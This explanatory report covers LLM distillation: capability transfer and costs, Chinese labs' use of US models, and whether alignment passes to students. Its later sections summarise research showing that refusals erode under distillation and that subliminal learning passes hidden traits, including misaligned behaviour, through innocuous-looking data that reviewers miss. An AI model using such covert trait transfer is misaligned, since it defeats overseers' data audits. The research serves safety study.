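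Chinese developers seem unsure how ordinary use of a foreign model differs from organised collection of its output for training. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that in recent months developers had asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, China's industry regulator, to explain the difference. The ministry did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

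## How much capability does distillation transfer, and at what cost?

A developer that trains on a rival's outputs and skips the rival's oversight is a competitive threat only if the resulting model is good. In 2023 researchers had reason to think it would not be. The evidence has changed considerably since then, mainly because student models now train on a different kind of output.

### Style without ability

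In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of publicly available ChatGPT conversations.

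About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data did not improve their scores.

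The student models imitated ChatGPT's style. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily miss the error.

Gudibande and colleagues had more success with a narrow target. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling those in Natural Questions, one of the factual tests. A student trained only on these pairs came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Scores also rose steadily with the size of the base model. The researchers reasoned that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the students' base models had, and that a set of conversations about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data could not close that gap. They advised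 open-source developers to build better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones.

### What reasoning traces added

A reasoning trace gives a student model much of the work behind an answer, while an ordinary ChatGPT answer from 2023 gave it little beyond the conclusion. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned a range of smaller open-weight models on them. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), these students did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

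Outsiders soon got a similar effect with far less data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest, spread over 50 subjects and weighted towards long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost tens of dollars to rent.

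The table combines the results in the s1 paper with scores for the smaller R1 students from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. AIME 2024 is a competition for strong secondary-school students, MATH is a wider set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions at PhD level. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
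|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point for s1 | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B with control of thinking length | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher of s1 | Not applicable | 60.0 | No score | No score |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion parameters | 800,000 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 800,000 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
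| R1 student, 14 billion | 800,000 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | Not applicable | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which the Qwen model solved 8, the s1 student 15, and the teacher 18. The student solved 17 when the researchers kept it reasoning longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The 32-billion-parameter R1 student closed about 86% of the gap between the same Qwen model and R1 on AIME, but only 58% on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge of science. Knowledge was also hard to transfer in the 2023 experiments.

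A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, and the researchers' grader marked only 53.6% of the s1 answers correct. The base model could probably already do most of the mathematics, and learned from the traces to work at length and check its work. The choice of examples mattered more than the quantity. When the researchers selected 1,000 examples at random, or for length or variety alone, the student did around 30% worse on AIME on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain.

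Part of the student's apparent skill was a subtler kind of imitation. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that distilled models appear to improve with longer thinking largely because cutting their reasoning short lowers their scores, and much less because extending it raises them. Models like R1, which learned to use more thinking time through reinforcement learning, do exceed their earlier best scores when given more of it.

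The benchmark scores are also less reliable than they look. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports the results of 25 runs of the 14-billion-parameter R1 student. On AIME 2024, its score varied between 56.7% and 80%, averaging 70%. On AIME 2025, which was held after DeepSeek released the student, it averaged 51%. The newer problems may be harder, but one would also expect a 19-point drop if the training data had included the older problems or close variants of them.

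### How much text alone can teach

DeepSeek could train its student models on R1's full output, including its reasoning traces, whereas a company distilling a competitor's model usually gets less. Epoch AI says the R1 students also had access to R1's token probabilities, but the s1 paper describes their training as supervised fine-tuning only, which a company that had bought only the text could also do. The sellers of leading proprietary models have since hidden their models' reasoning traces or replaced them with summaries.

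In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a student model can still learn from the reasoning text that commercial frontier models show. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on this text. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.43% after training on questions and final answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, the reasoning text raised its score from 1% to between 12% and 16%. The starting score on GSM8K suggests that the model hardly worked through the problems, so the reasoning text may have mainly taught it how to approach them. Still, the comparison with training on answers alone shows that the reasoning text provides most of the benefit, and that a summary is enough to transfer much of it.

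The choice of teacher makes a large difference to how much capability distillation transfers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment with students of under a billion parameters and two 8-billion-parameter teachers, only one of which was a reasoning model. On a checklist for written summaries, the reasoning teacher scored 88.6 and its student 75.1, while the other teacher scored 68.8 and its student 56.9. Without distillation the student scored about 56, so the reasoning teacher closed about 58% of the gap between itself and the untrained student, and the other teacher closed almost none. The reasoning teacher had no such advantage in sorting text into fixed categories, where the two teachers tied and their students scored within a few points of each other.

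Long tasks are a harder test because the student has to act, see what happens and recover. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let a student consult a stronger model through text during training, then tested it without that help on five kinds of task. A student that learned only from its own successful attempts succeeded 52.1% of the time. One that imitated the stronger model's replies reached 55.4%, and one that used the consultations to correct its own attempts reached 59.8%. Text access to the stronger model therefore raised the success rate by between three and eight percentage points, with the smaller gain coming from imitation.

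All of these gains came where the student model started weak. When Chi and colleagues trained a competent 14-billion-parameter model on GPT-5-Chat's answers to ordinary user requests, its score on similar requests rose by less than a point. A company that wants to catch up has to find the skills its own model lacks and ask the stronger model about those.

### What the student's developer must still supply

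Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who helped build the open Olmo 3 model, wrote in August 2026 that prompts are now often the hardest part of distillation to obtain. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he estimates that a typical fine-tuning set contains around a million prompts. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

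The student's developer also needs a good base model. In the table above, the 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on the same 800,000 examples as the 32-billion-parameter one but scored less than half as much on AIME. The larger student is also close in size to the part of its teacher that runs at any one time, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training its ordinary counterpart. A ratio that large presumably excludes the compute that someone has to pay for to pretrain the base model.

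The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that teams building open reasoning datasets struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often made a better teacher. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects in February, he adds that outputs from some teachers make a student worse, for reasons researchers find hard to predict. A student can also surpass its teacher, because a developer can train it further by other means. Lambert's example is a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation inside the company.

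Most of that further training is reinforcement learning, where distillation saves less. The student has to learn from its own attempts at problems, and producing them takes most of the computing, according to Lambert. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, bases its case against the importance of distillation mainly on this point. It argues that a teacher's traces help a model solve enough problems at the start for reinforcement learning to get going, and that the big gains come afterwards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71% on AIME 2024 by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's traces to start from.

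*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counters that a head start compounds. A model that has learned from better traces can solve more of the practice problems, so it learns from harder ones and develops better strategies, which can feed into the next generation. A leading American model can also grade work that a simple program cannot check, such as the translation of a whole codebase into another programming language. Lambert doubts that the grading matters much in practice, because model graders are unreliable in reinforcement learning and the strongest models cost too much to use at that volume.

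Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation can let a developer come close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. On MATH, the models distilled from R1 matched models that had used orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu did together, so a several-fold saving would narrow their disadvantage without removing it.

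### What the answers cost

The bill for the answers themselves is easy to estimate. With $N$ exchanges of $L$ output tokens each and a price of $P$ dollars per million output tokens, the cost is

$$C = \frac{N \times L \times P}{10^6}$$

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but did not say how long they were. If each had 4,000 output tokens, the total was 64 billion, which would have cost $1.28 million at $20 per million. That price is midway between Anthropic's list prices at the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($15) and Claude Opus 4.5 ($25).

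| Output tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $15 | Cost at $20 | Cost at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | $0.24 million | $0.32 million | $0.40 million |
| 4,000 | 64 billion | $0.96 million | $1.28 million | $1.60 million |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $2.40 million | $3.20 million | $4.00 million |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $6.00 million | $8.00 million | $10.00 million |

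The last row reflects Lambert's view that exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens are plausible, which would make the total 150 to 400 billion tokens. He compares this with Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data and says that much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

Every 10,000 input tokens of code or instructions sent with each request would add $0.5 to $0.8 million at list price, before any discount for repeated text. Access through resellers or subscriptions may also have cost less than list price. Under the middle assumptions, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would have cost about $12 million.

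These sums are small compared with the cost of human data. An exchange of 4,000 tokens at $20 per million costs eight cents, while a single human judgement of which of two answers is better costs a dollar or more. The Zyphra researcher says American laboratories pay data companies billions of dollars for experts in mathematics, science and medicine to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He says Western laboratories "distill from humans", while Chinese laboratories distil from Western ones and from each other.

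The best-known figure for cheap Chinese AI, DeepSeek's $5.6 million, is an estimate of the cost of the final training run for V3, the base model for R1. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The company said this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Leaving out experiments matters most, because laboratories use most of their compute on them. According to Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

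The US security agencies objected that the $5.6 million figure omits the cost of distilled data. That cost was probably minor. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples R1 generated for its student models came to about 4 billion tokens, while CNAS quotes a figure of 6.4 billion. At $20 per million, buying that many tokens from an American company would cost $80,000 to $128,000. DeepSeek would have had to buy 280 billion tokens to double the $5.6 million, and nobody has published evidence that it bought anything close to that before January 2025. The stronger objection is that the price of an answer covers only a small fraction of what OpenAI spent developing the model, so a developer that buys answers can avoid far more spending than the answers cost.

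### Whether distillation narrowed the gap

Laboratory results show that distillation can substantially improve a model's abilities at low cost. They do not show how much of Chinese models' progress came from distillation, and that progress is consistent with more than one explanation.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Just Security, a law and policy journal, estimates that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The two estimates cover different models and years, so they do not show that the lag has shrunk.

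*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gives a longer series on the same index. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and had widened to about 9 by November 2025. These values are approximate because SCSP read them off a chart. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

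The timing fits poorly with the view that distillation caused most of the narrowing. The lead shrank fastest before the large campaigns that Anthropic has counted, although OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek was already using its models by then. The lead grew during 2025, when the US agencies say several campaigns were under way. It might have grown more without distillation, but the index can't show this. SCSP, which supports tougher measures against distillation, makes the same point: "Convergence does not establish causation."

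CNAS explains that directly measuring how much capability distillation transfers isn't feasible, because it would require training a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag further on abstract puzzles. This could be because science and programming skills are easier to extract, or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into the most useful skills.

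CNAS therefore relies on indirect evidence. If distillation were not worthwhile, it argues, capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error". The cost estimate weakens this argument, because a practice that costs a few million dollars is worth continuing even if it helps only modestly. The popularity of distillation shows only that it is worth more than a few million dollars.

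CNAS also notes that China has a less developed industry for supplying expert-written training data, and infers that Chinese developers may depend on American models instead. The Zyphra researcher instead believes that Chinese companies use models because they are cheaper and less trouble than people, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the work if needed. He has some stake in the matter, since he says Zyphra also prefers to distil from models.

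Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed a US official's claim that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, according to a Reuters review of Chinese documents carried by Khaleej Times. The published evidence supports their view more than the official's. It suggests that distillation saves compute and gives models a faster start in new skills, but R1-Zero's results and the cost of reinforcement learning make it hard to treat other factors as secondary. Lambert goes further and says distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has grown. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, contrary to the White House's claim.

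### What happened when the defences improved

If Chinese developers depend heavily on American outputs, losing access should slow them down. The first reports of this happening came in autumn 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story of 26 November, says that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly delayed the roughly 3-trillion-parameter model, and that the new US licensing rule on overseas computing could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

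This is the most direct evidence so far that distillation matters to a leading Chinese developer, but it comes from one anonymous source, who said the safeguards were only part of the reason for the delay. Flagship models also run late for ordinary reasons, and a company has some interest in blaming American restrictions. Three days before the story appeared, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that claim holds up, Z.AI could still make progress through engineering while it struggled to collect answers for distillation.

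Moonshot's main problem is hardware. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of the same Reuters reporting, says that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has also begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use. It has denied that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture.

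In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects defences against distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on computing power, because the defences interfere with the later training that produces updates between major releases, while the limits affect the long pretraining runs that flagships need. The Z.AI case does not fit this neatly, since the update came out and the flagship was late. But flagships go through later training too, and Z.AI's new chip constraints arrived only on 19 November, when the model was already due.

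How long such a setback would last is a matter of judgement. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a 2026 commentary, predicts that it would be temporary and hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have their own data from phones, video and other products. The Zyphra researcher also expects no massive effect. By their reasoning, a developer that lost access would spend more on human experts, use more compute on its own attempts, or switch to another teacher model, as Moonshot reportedly did. Open-weight models make switching hard to prevent, because a developer can run them on its own chips and collect as many answers as those chips can produce.

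## Does a teacher model's alignment pass to the student?

A developer that buys a leading model's answers can gain some of its skill cheaply. If the copy also learned the teacher's good conduct, the developer would get part of the teacher's oversight for free, and the copy would be less dangerous. Anthropic and the White House say the conduct does not carry over. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". According to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in his April memo that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

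Anthropic describes safeguards that disappear whether or not anyone intends it, while Kratsios describes a decision to remove them. His wording would fit an open-weight model better, since anyone who downloads one can train its refusals away. The developer of a distilled model never has the teacher's safeguards, so it has none to strip. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the memo also acknowledges that copies lack the full capabilities of the originals.

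On the other hand, training on millions of Claude's answers teaches a student to write as Claude does. Along with Claude's skills, the student might learn to decline some dangerous requests, warn about risky steps and keep a civil tone.

### What the training objective leaves open

A teacher's alignment may or may not pass to the student, depending on which prompts the developer collects, because the training objective covers only those prompts. If they include requests for help with a crime, together with the teacher's refusals, the student learns to refuse. Training on only programming and mathematics does not reward the student for refusing harmful requests.

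Anthropic says the campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all targeted Claude's agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, which fits the second case. A developer that wants working code has no use for refusals and would probably discard any it collected.

The developer can even have the teacher write examples of behavior it would not show by itself. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use these to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics. A student trained on this text would learn to evade the questions without learning how Claude itself answers them.

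A base model without safety training has no refusals to lose, so most experiments start with an instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then measure how many harmful requests the model still refuses after distillation.

### Refusals erode on harmless data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small instruction-tuned models from larger ones of the same families. The teachers, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, had all been through safety training. The students were trained on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities.

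The researchers also varied the format of the training text. Chat models normally receive their input in a chat template, which adds special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. In the non-chat condition, the researchers left these markers out. They tested every student in the chat format on harmful requests from four benchmarks and measured the attack success rate, the share of these requests that got a harmful answer. The table gives the results on two of the benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, in per cent.

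| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Distilled, non-chat format | Distilled, chat format | Trained on reference answers only, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
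| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe, and in two of the six cases the attack success rate more than tripled. Changes on the other two benchmarks were smaller, at most about eight percentage points. A well-behaved teacher therefore did not preserve the student's refusals when the data contained no harmful requests for the teacher to refuse.

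The last column suggests that the teacher was not the main cause either. Training on the reference answers alone, without a teacher, did about as much damage as distillation did to the Gemma student on SORRY-Bench and to the Qwen student on both benchmarks. Distillation did clearly more damage to the Llama and Gemma students, but only on HarmBench. Much of the erosion seems to come from any further training that leaves safety out.

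Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their results suggest that the combination matters most. When only the student used the chat format, the Llama student's HarmBench rate was 13.4%, barely above its starting point. It was 11.4% when only the teacher used the format and 39.8% when both did. The Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rates in the same three conditions were 18.3%, 16.9% and 51.4%.

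The chat format also improved the students' usefulness more. The Llama student's instruction-following score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with the chat format and to 24.8 without it. A developer that wants a good chatbot thus has a reason to choose the format that reduces safety more.

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of turning an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model: fine-tuning it on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They compared each result with a matching instruction-tuned model. The distilled models avoided giving harmful answers to 20% of adversarial prompts, compared with 80% for their instruction-tuned counterparts.

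The other two methods also changed the models' behavior. With neutral instructions, the toxicity score was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after fine-tuning on traces. Developers often get such traces from a stronger model, which makes that method close to distillation. Reinforcement learning uses no text from a teacher, so copying cannot explain the rise in toxicity there. The training rewarded the model for good reasoning but not for keeping its earlier restraint.

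The models fine-tuned on traces became more compliant in some ways, but they also refused 82.7% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, up from 0.5%. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 59.1% to 25.7%. They had become worse at telling when to refuse, which a count of refusals alone would not show.

### The right answer without the restraint

A student model can learn the teacher's conclusions without learning to express them as carefully. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DART*, using questions about demographic groups. The student had to decide whether a correct answer depended on a real difference between groups, then explain its decision in a few sentences. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but a company may not consider ethnicity when it hires a programmer.

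Safety-trained models do badly on this task because they tend to treat all such questions alike. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 39.0% right. The researchers asked a teacher model to explain the correct decision for each training question, told it to avoid repeating or elaborating harmful content, and fine-tuned the student on the explanations. Accuracy rose to about 68%.

The student's explanations became more harmful at the same time, a change Pan and colleagues call harm drift. Before training, the student wrongly said that the diocese should ignore religion, but its explanation was harmless. After training, it gave the right decision but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A test of the decisions alone would have recorded an improvement.

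The teacher could still explain the same decisions safely when the researchers asked again with stricter instructions. Training the student on these safer explanations cut cases of harm drift by 72.6% and left accuracy at 68.8%. As the paper describes it, the researchers trained on harmful cases they had found in their test questions, so the reduction may be partly due to memorisation.

Some of the teacher's original explanations also contained harmful elaboration, despite the instructions, and the student may have copied it. The experiment therefore does not clearly show that the student learned the teacher's reasoning but not its restraint. Still, the teacher mostly showed restraint, and the student was less careful after training than before.

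### Refusals pass when the developer asks for them

Distillation can also strengthen refusals if the developer designs it to. For *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher from the student itself. They compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions and added the difference to its activations as it ran. The altered model refused everything, including harmless requests. They used it to pick out 50 tokens typical of a refusal. The student then answered 100 harmful requests, and training moved its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

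| Student | Average attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.59% | 1.48% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.87% | 0.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.26% | 4.06% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.75% | 3.54% |

The averages cover seven safety benchmarks. General ability hardly changed. The Qwen2.5 model's average over five tests went from 68.9 to 69.2, and none of the four models lost a full point. A hundred prompts is very few for this field, and a rival that wanted more refusals could use many more prompts.

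But the students already refused most harmful requests, so the method only strengthened an existing tendency, and only slightly in the Llama models. It also requires access to the model's activations and probabilities, and someone who buys only the teacher's text doesn't have the teacher's. The buyer could instead send harmful requests to a proprietary model, keep the refusals and fine-tune on them. Some of the seller's oversight would then pass to the buyer, but only because the buyer chose to collect the refusals.

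### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments so far suggest that a student learns good or bad conduct only from data that show it. Cloud and colleagues reported an exception in 2025, in a paper *Nature* published the following year. They found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the best-known version. They gave a teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction, that told it to love a particular animal. They then asked it to continue lists of random numbers, threw out any reply that contained more than numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest. A student that began as the same model, without the system prompt, trained on these lists. Asked for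 its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

Other experiments tested preferences for actors and politicians. A Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. It also became more willing to name a favourite politician at all, which untreated models had declined to do 20 to 25% of the time. When the teacher's trait was a love of pandas, a classifier could barely tell its number lists from an ordinary teacher's, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

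In the original work, Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour, and they used computer code and reasoning traces as training data as well as numbers. The effect matters for safety because a developer who reads the training data would find nothing wrong with it.

Cloud and colleagues backed the result with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. A simplified version shows why the starting point matters. Suppose training shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. For an input $x$, let the matrix $J_x$ give the rate at which each output changes with each parameter at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output then changes by approximately $J_x\Delta$.

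The student takes one small step, of size $\eta$, to reduce half the average squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's on inputs from some distribution $D$. Its parameters move by

$$\delta = \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[J_x^{\top}J_x\big]\,\Delta$$

and the overlap between the student's move and the teacher's shift is

$$\Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\big]\;\geq\;0$$

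An average of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's shift. The student moves towards the shift whenever the shift affects the outputs on $D$, even if $D$ consists only of number lists. If the teacher's shift was a training step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step will, to a first approximation, increase the student's preference for owls too or leave it unchanged.

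The argument covers only a single small step and gives no estimate of the effect's size. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters changed, but a system prompt does not change them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) treats the effect of a trait as a direction in the model's internal activations, which the student learns to reproduce. In its experiments, traits that the researchers could not induce by adding such a direction also did not pass to the student through the numbers.

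### When the base models differ

The proof gives no guarantee for a student whose initial parameters differ from the teacher's. The gap between the two models' outputs then reflects all their differences, and the teacher's shift $\Delta$ need not correspond to any useful direction in the student's parameter space. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and later work has mostly confirmed that transfer is weak or absent.

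*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports tests in which OLMo and Qwen models each taught the other, using the number lists and three animals. With OLMo as the teacher, the Qwen student named its teacher's animal less often than it had before training. The rate fell from 2.0% to 1.2% for cats, from 10.1% to 5.2% for dogs and from 8.4% to 2.6% for tigers. With Qwen as the teacher, the OLMo student's rate rose by about a percentage point or less for cats and dogs and fell from 11.3% to 6.2% for tigers.

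The same limit applied when the trait was a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters in words with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student that started as the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved by about 17 points at letter counting after training on those answers. A control student, trained on an ordinary teacher's answers, stayed at 26.6%. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, did not improve. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the untrained model.

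More sensitive tests do find some transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small base models whose developers had released versions that differ in only one respect, such as the initial weights or the order of the pretraining data. They trained many students on number lists and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal for those students only.

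| How teacher and student differ | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (160 against 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia against OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is therefore possible without a shared starting point, and the researchers' statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation. The effect was usually small, although one student with different initial weights and data order gained 61 points. These models are tiny by current standards, and the trait was a preference for an animal. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found limits to the strict rule that transfer requires a shared starting point.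 The rule held in a toy network, where the researchers could predict before any training that transfer would fail between different starting points, but it did not hold in their larger-scale test.

A teacher model may pass more of its traits to a student from another model family through ordinary prose than through numbers. In an experiment known as phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to that preference. Students from other families still picked it up. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over why. Follow-up work found that the filtered answers kept faint traces of the preference, which people and model judges could often spot. If that explains the transfer, the students learned from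 the meaning of the text, as in any distillation, and the filters had missed some of it.

### How strong the effect gets

Within a model family, the strength of the transfer depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. When they adjusted all of a student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they kept those weights fixed and trained the smallest possible adapter, a set of added weights that allows only a very simple change, the figure was 87%.

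They had expected the opposite, since developers use such limits to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much. Penalties on the size of the change also strengthened the transfer, as did more data, provided the examples were new rather than repeated. The researchers hypothesize that the constraints push the student toward the simplest change that fits the data, and that a general liking for cats is simpler than thousands of separate adjustments to numbers.

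Van der Weijden and colleagues also found that transfer varies by model. It was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral-8B. They suspect that differences in the models' later training explain this, but did not test it.

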